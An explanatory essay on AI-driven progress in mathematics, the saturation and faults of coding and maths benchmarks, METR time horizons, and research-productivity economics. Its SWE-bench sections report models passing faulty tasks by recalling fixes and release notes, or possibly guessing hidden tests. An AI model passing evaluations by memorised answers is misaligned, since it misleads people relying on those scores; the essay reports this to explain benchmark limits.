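The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, determine how irregularly the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. If no zero has a real part above some number $B$, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ is wrong by at most about $x^B$. For primes up to $10^{24}$, that bound is about $10^{12}$ if $B$ is 1/2 and $10^{21}$ if $B$ is 7/8.

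Before October 2026 nobody had proved such a bound for any $B$ below 1. Mathematicians knew of regions without zeros next to the line where the real part is 1, but *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that these regions get narrower as one moves up the line. OpenAI's October release included a proof for $B = 7/8$, which gives a strip of fixed width without zeros. The proof covers the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ....

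This proof itself built on earlier human work. It relied partly on techniques pioneered by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and introduced no new concepts. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Other papers followed within weeks. In *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, Liu (2026) kept OpenAI's strategy but varied three parameters, lowering the bound from 0.875 to 0.874957. The reduction is about 0.01% of the distance from 0.875 to 0.5. Liu also proved that no other choice of parameters does better within the same system of estimates, so this way of improving the bound was already exhausted.

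*A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used the strip as a hypothesis instead. The constant $\Lambda$ is 0 if the Riemann hypothesis is true and positive if it is false. The best upper bound had been 0.2. The strip alone gives a weaker bound of 0.28, but combined with new arguments it gives 0.13963.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November superseded both results for the zeta function, because it lowers the bound to 1/2 and shows that $\Lambda$ is zero. Results for other functions have lasted longer. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the work to number fields. In *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Thorner (2026) proved that no zeros have real part above 1 − 1/6000. This bound is much weaker than 7/8, but it holds for the zeta function of every number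 field. Thorner's strategy came from recent work on a different question, Artin's primitive root conjecture. An AI system called AxiomProver generated the proofs and verified them in Lean.

### Did the Riemann proof use the strip?

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof six weeks after OpenAI released the strip, but the proof does not work by extending that strip from 7/8 to 1/2. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, describes a direct argument whose hard part is an upper bound, only slightly larger than $x^{1/2}$, for certain weighted sums over primes. A zero with real part $\beta$ above 1/2 would make such a sum swing up and down by roughly $x^\beta$, which would break the bound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also starts without an existing strip and deduces the hypothesis from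 an inequality of this kind and two estimates that follow from older theorems.

Alpöge did take an idea from the October release, but from a different, weaker result about Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1. Alpöge recognised the result's argument as a simple form of a method by Sergei Stepanov. The result would have seemed redundant to anyone ranking the results by strength, because a strip without zeros already excludes Siegel zeros.

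Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. One constructs a polynomial of degree $D$ that is zero at all $N$ solutions. If each solution is a root of multiplicity $M$, then

$$NM \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{M}.$$

A higher multiplicity gives a better bound. Mathematicians had used this idea to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody knew what could serve as multiplicity for ordinary whole numbers. The argument about Siegel zeros corresponded to a multiplicity of one. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Claude imitated higher multiplicities with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{x}$ lifts for sums up to $x$.

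The October release helped with the Riemann hypothesis, but the useful part was a method whose own theorem was already obsolete, so a list of solved problems would miss the connection. We can't know how long Alpöge and Claude would have taken without the hint. An August result on the Riemann zeta function had much less promise as a stepping stone. Claude had raised the share of zeros proved to have real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic did not expect those techniques to prove the whole hypothesis.

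The theorem itself was useful at once, because many results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, or its version for Dirichlet L-functions, no longer need the assumption. One is Gary Miller's 1976 proof that a simple test recognises primes quickly and without error, although a different test had achieved this unconditionally in 2002. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from a strip, so by that measure the harder theorem added less than the easier one.

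The new technique is taking longer to spread. The original Lean proof has about 17 million lines. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000, which shows how much easier it is to improve a proof than to find it. A version that people can follow has been harder to produce. Rubinstein's 265-page draft reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, December 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the key arithmetic bound.

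### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The official Navier–Stokes prize problem allows a solver to show that a smooth flow can break down under a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's model did this in September. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working with AI, showed that a flow can break down with no outside force. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this result is stronger. It implies the September theorem because a force of zero is also smooth.

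The order of publication is a poor guide to who influenced whom here. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster and Alpöge had found a breakdown in August in the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning of their method, and that OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, an unpublished result made the September solution of Navier–Stokes easier, whereas OpenAI's account implies that the two teams reached their results independently. In either case, Buckmaster and Alpöge didn't need OpenAI's solution to start on the problem, though it may have helped them finish.

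Simultaneous discovery has become common enough that it could explain many apparent chains, in which one solution seems to lead to the next. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes three groups that produced very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige almost at the same time, two of them using AI. After Alpöge posted Claude Fable's counterexample to another famous conjecture, an internal OpenAI model replicated it. When a new model makes many problems solvable, their solutions come out close together even if none of them helps with the others.

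Litt notes that such duplicated work still yields a little information, namely that existing models can solve the problem. That can be valuable to know. OpenAI's August proof of Ehrhart's conjecture, for example, convinced Alpöge that Navier–Stokes would be solved too, because the proof accurately handled the solutions of a difficult differential equation. It gave Alpöge evidence of the model's ability but did not make Navier–Stokes any easier.

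An experiment could test whether a later problem was solved because an earlier solution helped or because the solver had improved. Researchers could give one model the later problem many times, including the earlier proof in half the attempts, and compare the solve rates. For the sum-product problem, they could use a model from before May 2026 and add only the hint to try number fields of high degree.

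### Elliptic curves

Some older chains of results are easier to follow because the first result showed exactly what remained to be proved. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. By 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had shown that no such procedure exists if equations of this kind can describe a certain kind of very fast growth. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that they can, which completed the proof.

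Later mathematicians reduced the question for the whole numbers of larger number fields to finding certain elliptic curves. Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano found these curves in 2024 using a theorem about patterns in primes. Neither result answers the corresponding question about *rational* solutions, which needs further ideas.

These curves have equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. A line through two rational points on the curve normally meets it at a third, so a few solutions can generate infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. For their proof, Koymans and Pagano needed curves whose rank is positive and stays the same over a larger number field.

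Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and that record stood until 2024, when he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. These searches used the technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

Progress sped up from one step in eighteen years to three steps in four months, but it came from running an old method better. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same months, and the record-setting searches took no new method from that proof. Solving one problem helps with another only if the two are usefully connected, and two problems in number theory may not be.

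The stock of possible records may also be finite here, though nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. A heuristic argument by Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Wood predicts that only finitely many essentially different elliptic curves have a rank above 21. If so, there is a highest rank, and no solver can raise the record beyond it.

### Where new problems come from

Solutions also raise new questions. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a series of increasingly general conjectures that starts with the Riemann hypothesis. The November proof also settled the second, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and attention has moved to the third, the extended Riemann hypothesis. The sum-product counterexample raised the question of which number systems allow such a counterexample.

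Suppose that each solution leads on average to $m$ new problems worth solving, and that somebody eventually solves them all. A stock of $N$ problems then yields

$$N + mN + m^2N + \dots = \frac{N}{1-m}$$

solutions if $m$ is below 1. With $m$ at 0.5, a stock of 1,000 problems yields 2,000 solutions before it runs out. With $m$ at 0.9 it yields 10,000, and with $m$ at 1 or above it never runs out. Nobody has measured $m$, and small differences in it matter a great deal once it is close to 1.

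Even a large $m$ doesn't guarantee a supply of easy problems. Bloom and colleagues needed only slight changes to extend their construction to another family of number systems, so they included that result in the same paper. Easy consequences like this seldom appear on lists of open problems. The questions that do are mostly ones the authors couldn't answer with their new method, such as the sum-product conjecture for whole numbers. A generalisation is also at least as hard as the original problem for a solver starting from nothing, because solving the general problem also solves the original.

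Tao worries that people are using up good problems faster than they replace them, partly because mathematicians may stop sharing them. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Anderson asked Claude to choose the three most promising problems from lists in algebraic combinatorics, then set Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to work on them with no mathematical guidance. The models produced solutions to two of the three, each in about two hours. Anderson had not checked the solutions carefully or verified them in Lean, and Claude had picked the problems because they looked solvable, so we can't infer much from the experiment about the rest of the lists. Still, it shows why someone with a good problem and a student to train might now keep the problem private.

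Some mathematicians already share less of their work. Several colleagues told Litt that they no longer discuss work in progress. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Auffinger (2026) reports that colleagues plan to stop posting papers to the main public archive and that trainees are rushing theirs out because they fear being overtaken. These are anecdotes from two people. Litt also points to MathOverflow, where the numbers of questions and answers have both fallen since the beginning of 2025. Both were already declining slowly, partly because discussion had moved to other sites, so AI can't explain all of the fall.

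Litt then imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but progress still stalls. Careers still depend on papers, so people have models pick conjectures, solve them and write up the results, which hardly anyone reads. By about 2029 the models also build theories and pose conjectures themselves, while mathematicians lose touch with the subject. Litt says this is not a prediction and expects mathematicians to adapt.

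In this story, there are always more problems and models keep solving them, so a count of solved problems would show no stall. Progress stalls only if it means human understanding, or if nobody can tell which of the new questions are worth answering. The story also assumes that solving one problem stops making others easier. Bloom and colleagues found their counterexample because they had studied OpenAI's and saw what else it might be good for. If nobody reads the proofs, people can't make discoveries this way, unless models take over the reading. Models have begun to do some of this work. AxiomProver, for example, extended an existing strategy to every number field for Thorner.

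Auffinger is more hopeful about the supply of problems, expecting AI to lead mathematicians to new questions and other sciences to provide more. Biologists, in particular, have large, complicated data sets that existing mathematics doesn't handle well. Each field has contributed to the other before. Knot theory helped explain how enzymes untangle DNA, and attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift led to new kinds of random processes. Questions like these don't depend on the stock of old conjectures. But somebody has to turn a biologist's question into a precise mathematical one, and such exchanges have taken years of conversation, whereas OpenAI fully solved some 234 problems in a single release.

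## Benchmarks whose scores stop rising

Models work through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, much as they work through a list of open problems. They pass the easy tasks first, and the score rises more slowly once mostly hard ones are left. But a benchmark's grader can be wrong. If scores level off at 80%, the other 20% of the tasks may be too hard for current models, or the grader may reject every correct answer to them.

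### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older one and removed those that looked unfair.

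Scores rose fast at first, but in the six months before February 2026 the best one went only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the code that a correct solution doesn't need.
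- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution fails if it uses a different name. Another task comes from a fix for three bugs, and its tests cover all three even though its description covers only one.

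Faults like these limit the score a model can reach, however capable it is. If no model can pass the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 are sound, the highest possible score is 83.6%. As models approach that score, the faulty tasks make up a growing share of their failures.

| Score | Tasks failed | Sound tasks failed | Faulty share of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 168 | 33% |
| 74.9% | about 125 | about 43 | 65% |
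| 80.9% | about 95 | about 13 | 86% |
| 83.6% | 82 | 0 | 100% |

This is the same sorting effect, except that the tasks left over are impossible instead of hard. Faulty tasks make up a sixth of the benchmark but most of the tasks still unsolved at the end. On these assumptions, the six points gained in six months were a large improvement, because the number of sound tasks that the best model failed fell by more than two-thirds.

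The assumptions are too favorable to the models, though. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model the company checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks.

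A model with a score of 80.9% would have failed about 13 sound tasks (3%) if it passed none of the 82 faulty ones, but about 45 (11%) if it passed 31 of the faulty ones from memory. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% could come from better programming or better recall.

### Passing a broken test

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and a review by engineers found 249. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

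Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, but no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Its score amounts to about 587 tasks, and the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so it passed at least 105 broken ones. By the lower count of broken tasks, it passed at least 56.

Lenient tests that accept an incomplete fix can explain some of these passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1% (about 30). Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks (36 by the engineers' count) that had some other fault. It may have guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or seen the answers.

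Subtracting the share of faulty tasks from 100% doesn't give a reliable ceiling, because some faults lower scores and others raise them. A benchmark can have many faults of both kinds while its score is still rising quickly. The shape of SWE-Bench Pro's score curve, for example, gave no sign of its faults.

### Open problems that may have no solution

An engineer can read a software task and see that its test is unfair. An unfair grader for an unsolved mathematical problem is much harder to spot, because nobody has a solution to try on the grader.

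Epoch AI ran into this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that it launched in early 2026 with 14 problems and had expanded to 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the launch announcement, sorts them into four levels according to how much a solution would matter:

| Level | Example at the launch |
|---|---|
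| Moderately interesting | Construct graphs that prove a lower bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | Construct a certain kind of surface with as many singular points as one likes |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | Give an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one |

(A knot has unknotting number one if passing the string through itself once is enough to undo it.)

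The levels measure importance. Contributors estimated difficulty separately by guessing how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, and many contributors thought the guesses might be no better than noise.

A computer program, the verifier, checks each proposed solution. For the M₂₃ problem, a computer can quickly work out the symmetries of a given polynomial, even though no known search could find the right one. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can check infinitely many cases, so the solver has to submit an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a blind search.

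A problem in this benchmark can be unsolvable because the object it asks for doesn't exist, or because every example is too big for the verifier. Epoch AI aimed for problems that their contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, although mathematicians who gave figures between 50% and 80% were often very unsure. If each of the 50 problems had an 80% chance of being solvable, we would expect about ten to be unsolvable and a perfect solver to solve about 40.

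Epoch AI's record of changes shows problems leaving the benchmark for several reasons besides being solved.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | One unnamed in the record | Removed, because no solution would merit publication |
| 31 July | A surface with many singularities | Removed, because the verifier could miss correct solutions |
| 31 July | Knots with unknotting number one | Removed for the same reason |
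| 31 July | A Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | Removed as not notable enough |
| 11 August | A polynomial for M₂₃ | Solved, credited to humans |
| 12 August | A Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Solved, provisionally credited to AI |
| 16 September | Stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients | Removed, because any counterexample may be too large to check |

The two problems with bad verifiers may be solvable. A model could have solved either one and still scored zero on it, just as a programmer can fail a test because a function has the wrong name. The knot problem was also the example of a breakthrough given at launch, so this false ceiling was at the top of the scale. Only the September removal concerned whether a reachable solution exists.

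Credit for solutions is uncertain too. One member of the group that solved the M₂₃ problem said there was no clear boundary between the human and AI contributions, so Epoch AI counted the solution as a human result. In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and relabelled several. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories, so relabelling alone can raise the AI total.

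Even so, doubtful problems spoil some conclusions much more than others. Suppose a level has twelve problems and each has a 25% chance of being unsolvable. If AI solves nine and then gets stuck, the last three are no evidence of a limit, since three unsolvable problems is what one would expect. But if AI solves none of the twelve, unsolvable problems are a hopeless explanation. Even with a 40% chance for each, the probability that all twelve are unsolvable is

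$$0.4^{12} \approx 0.00002,$$

provided that the chances are independent. Epoch AI recommends reading the benchmark in this way, by asking whether AI has solved anything at a given level. By that standard the M₂₃ result matters a lot, because people working with AI had solved a "major advance" within months of the launch.

The benchmark also provides what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a "denominator", the total number of problems attempted, which announcements of successes usually leave out. Removing problems from the list makes this total a little less reliable. If designers drop a problem as too minor after AI has produced an answer to it, as it had for the one removed in March, the remaining problems will look harder for AI than the original list was.

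### Ten problems with known solutions

A benchmark can rule out impossible problems by using ones that somebody has solved but not published. First Proof did this in its second round, in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten research problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked. The contributors had kept the proofs off the internet and away from AI systems that might store them.

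First Proof tested four AI systems on ten problems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built on public models. About thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. On seven problems, at least one answer passed, meaning that the proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. On two more, the best answer needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the remaining one, Problem 4.

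This works as a control because it removes both faults described above. Every problem has a short solution, and human referees can accept a proof very different from the author's, which a fixed test might reject. For example, one system solved Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, by a new route that impressed the referees. When all four systems failed on Problem 4, it was therefore because they couldn't solve it in the 24 hours they had, not because the test was faulty.

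Ten problems is a small sample, and the score of seven combines the results of four systems. The test is also easier than open research in one way, since a solver working on an open problem doesn't know whether an eight-page proof exists.

It was also harder because First Proof had screened the problems. In late April the contributors tried them on several cheaper or less powerful models, including other versions of ChatGPT 5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. Those models solved none of the final ten. A chart of their scores would have been flat at zero, but other systems solved seven about a month later, so the zero reflected what those particular models could do in 30 minutes.

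The contributors had also recorded how long each proof took them, but these times are a poor guide to how hard the problems were for AI. Problem 5 took its three authors four to five weeks. Problem 4, the one problem on which no system made progress, took Larry Guth of MIT between three and four working days.

Problem 2 is a variant of an old conjecture about paper Möbius bands, which Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved after working on it off and on for about four years. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew the proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The time a problem takes depends on what the solver already knows, and models are trained on a great deal of text.

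In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra alone scored seven, matching the four systems' combined score in June. The two rounds used different problems, so they don't give an exact rate of progress, but they show no sign that AI had reached a ceiling in June.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Any fixed set of tasks eventually runs out of room. METR's time horizon avoids this by reporting how hard a task a model can do, instead of what share of the tasks it passes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR times skilled people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. Then it finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance on tasks that take a person two hours. (The model itself is usually several times faster.)

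METR (2026) gives the formula behind the estimate. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With $\beta$ at 0.6, for example, steady doubling of the horizon has the following effect:

| Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
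|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 75% | 24% |
| 12 hours | 82% | 33% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 42% |
| 48 hours | 91% | 53% |
| 96 hours | 94% | 63% |

Although the rate of progress has not changed, the gains on a benchmark of one-hour tasks shrink from seven points to three, which someone might mistake for a slowdown. On 40-hour tasks, the gains stay at about ten points.

The doubling time bears on the low-hanging-fruit argument because doublings would take longer and longer if each step into harder tasks were more difficult for AI developers than the last and their effort stayed the same. Instead, doublings have become more frequent. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published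 on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra now has a horizon of about one working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

The trend shows that AI keeps managing harder tasks, but not that each step takes the same effort, because developers' effort has changed over time.

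Doublings of the time horizon are also not necessarily equal steps for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So some of the earlier growth came easily, but that can't explain the doublings since horizons passed half an hour.

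Human time also leaves much of a particular task's difficulty unexplained, as it did for Guth's problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

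### A shortage of long tasks

An estimate of a model's time horizon is only as reliable as the test tasks of about that length. In March 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, and none took longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

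Because there are so few long tasks, a few results can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions were public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the drop came from a group of five machine-learning research tasks that the model happened to be very good at.

The human times are also rough. People have not completed every long task, so METR estimates some of the times, and a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are.

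A faulty easy task can raise a model's measured time horizon, even though it would lower the score on an ordinary benchmark. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve has to pass near all the data, so a few failures on trivial tasks flatten it, and a flatter curve stays above 50% success at longer task lengths.

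The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, each model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR's most skilled people tended to take on the hardest tasks. If they did, the times for those tasks would be too short, which would distort the trend.

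The November update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People, not a hidden test, judged the designs, so the failure looks like a real limit of those models. But a count of useful designs would stay at zero even if the designs were improving, as long as none was good enough yet.

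Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time-horizon trend badly overstates what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may arise because METR bases task lengths on people who are new to a project, while the companies base them on employees who know it well and work faster. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, and a constant difference between newcomers and employees can't explain that.

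## Research productivity in science and industry

METR's trend doesn't show whether each doubling of the time horizon took AI developers more effort than the last. Economists have asked the same question about older technologies, which have decades of records on both progress and effort.

The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. To calculate research productivity, they measure progress by the growth rate of some output and effort by the number of researchers trying to raise it. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

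### Eighteen times the researchers

From the early 1970s, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years for four decades, or about 35% growth a year. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold as well.

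They found similar declines in other fields:

- Corn and soybean yields kept growing at a fairly steady rate, but research on better seed for these crops rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009.
- Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold from 1970 to the mid-2010s. The number of new drugs approved each year only about doubled, so research productivity fell by a factor of five.
- In the mid-1980s, the years of life saved from cancer came to more than eight per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial. By 2006 the figure was just over one.
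- In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

The last item uses total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more workers and more machines don't explain. Economists treat it as a rough measure of technology.

All these figures measure progress in percentages, which is a demanding standard. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. With 18 times as many researchers by the end, each one was adding more than 50,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in 1971. Research productivity fell only in the sense that each researcher contributed a smaller percentage increase. Progress on a list of open problems is usually measured by the number solved, so a fall in research productivity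 as economists define it needn't mean that researchers make fewer discoveries.

### The model

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the equation behind these comparisons. Let $A$ be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and $R$ the research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta},$$

where $\dot A$ is the amount by which $A$ rises per year.

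The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how fast further percentage improvements get harder as the technology advances, and a value of 0 means they don't get harder.

Suppose that $A$ grows at a constant rate $g_A$, and that effort grows at rate $g_R$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

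$$\ln g_A = \lambda \ln R - \beta \ln A.$$

The left side is constant, so the right side must be too. Each year $\ln R$ rises by $g_R$ and $\ln A$ rises by $g_A$, so $\lambda g_R$ must equal $\beta g_A$, and

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R.$$

If $\beta$ is above zero, steady progress needs steadily growing effort. An 18-fold rise in effort over a little more than forty years is about 7% a year. Chip density grew at 35% a year, so if $\lambda$ is 1, $\beta$ is 7/35, or 0.2.

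For the US economy, Jones puts $\beta$ at about 3, again assuming that $\lambda$ is 1. Each time a technology doubles, the research effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate is multiplied by $2^{\beta}$, which is 8 for the economy and 1.15 for chips. Each doubling for chips therefore took 15% more researchers than the one before, and after 21 doublings the number of researchers was about 18 times the starting level.

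Measured per year, though, research productivity fell slightly faster for chips (about 7%) than for the US economy (about 5%). Chip density doubled every two years, while US productivity takes several decades to double, so the small increases for chips came much more often.

The figures for single technologies can't show that research as a whole is getting harder, because researchers who find chips hard to improve can move to another technology. The figure for the whole economy avoids this objection because it includes every new technology they move to. But it is a cruder measurement, since many things besides research affect economic growth and, as Jones warns, countries also grow by using ideas from abroad. Neither kind of evidence would be convincing alone, but they have different weaknesses and both suggest that research is getting harder.

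### If effort stopped growing

Chip progress did not slow for four decades, even as research productivity fell, because companies kept hiring more researchers.

In the model, progress doesn't reach a plateau even if effort stops growing. With $R$ fixed, $A^{\beta}$ rises by the same amount every year. If the growth rate starts at $g_0$, then after $t$ years it is

$$\frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}.$$

This has the same form as the solve rate for a list whose problems follow a gamma distribution. The growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

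For example, in an economy with $\beta = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, research effort has to grow at 4.5% a year to keep technology growing at 1.5% a year. The table compares this with an economy where effort stays fixed. All levels start at 1.

| Years from now | Effort needed for steady growth | Technology with that effort | Technology with fixed effort | Growth rate with fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
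| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 3.1 | 1.45 | 1.29 | 0.71% |
| 50 | 9.5 | 2.12 | 1.48 | 0.46% |
| 100 | 90 | 4.48 | 1.77 | 0.27% |

If research effort keeps growing, each researcher is only a ninetieth as productive after a century, but technology still advances at 1.5% a year. If effort stays fixed, technology's growth rate halves in about 22 years, but technology still improves by 77% over the century.

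The slowdown would come sooner for chips, because research effort on them had been growing faster. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, the growth rate of chip density would halve in about 14 years. Density would still rise 32-fold in that time, compared with nearly 150-fold if effort had kept growing.

The equation has no upper limit on $A$, but real technologies may have one. A transistor can't be smaller than an atom, for example, and decades of steady doubling didn't show how close that limit was. An estimate of $\beta$ from past growth therefore can't rule out a later plateau.

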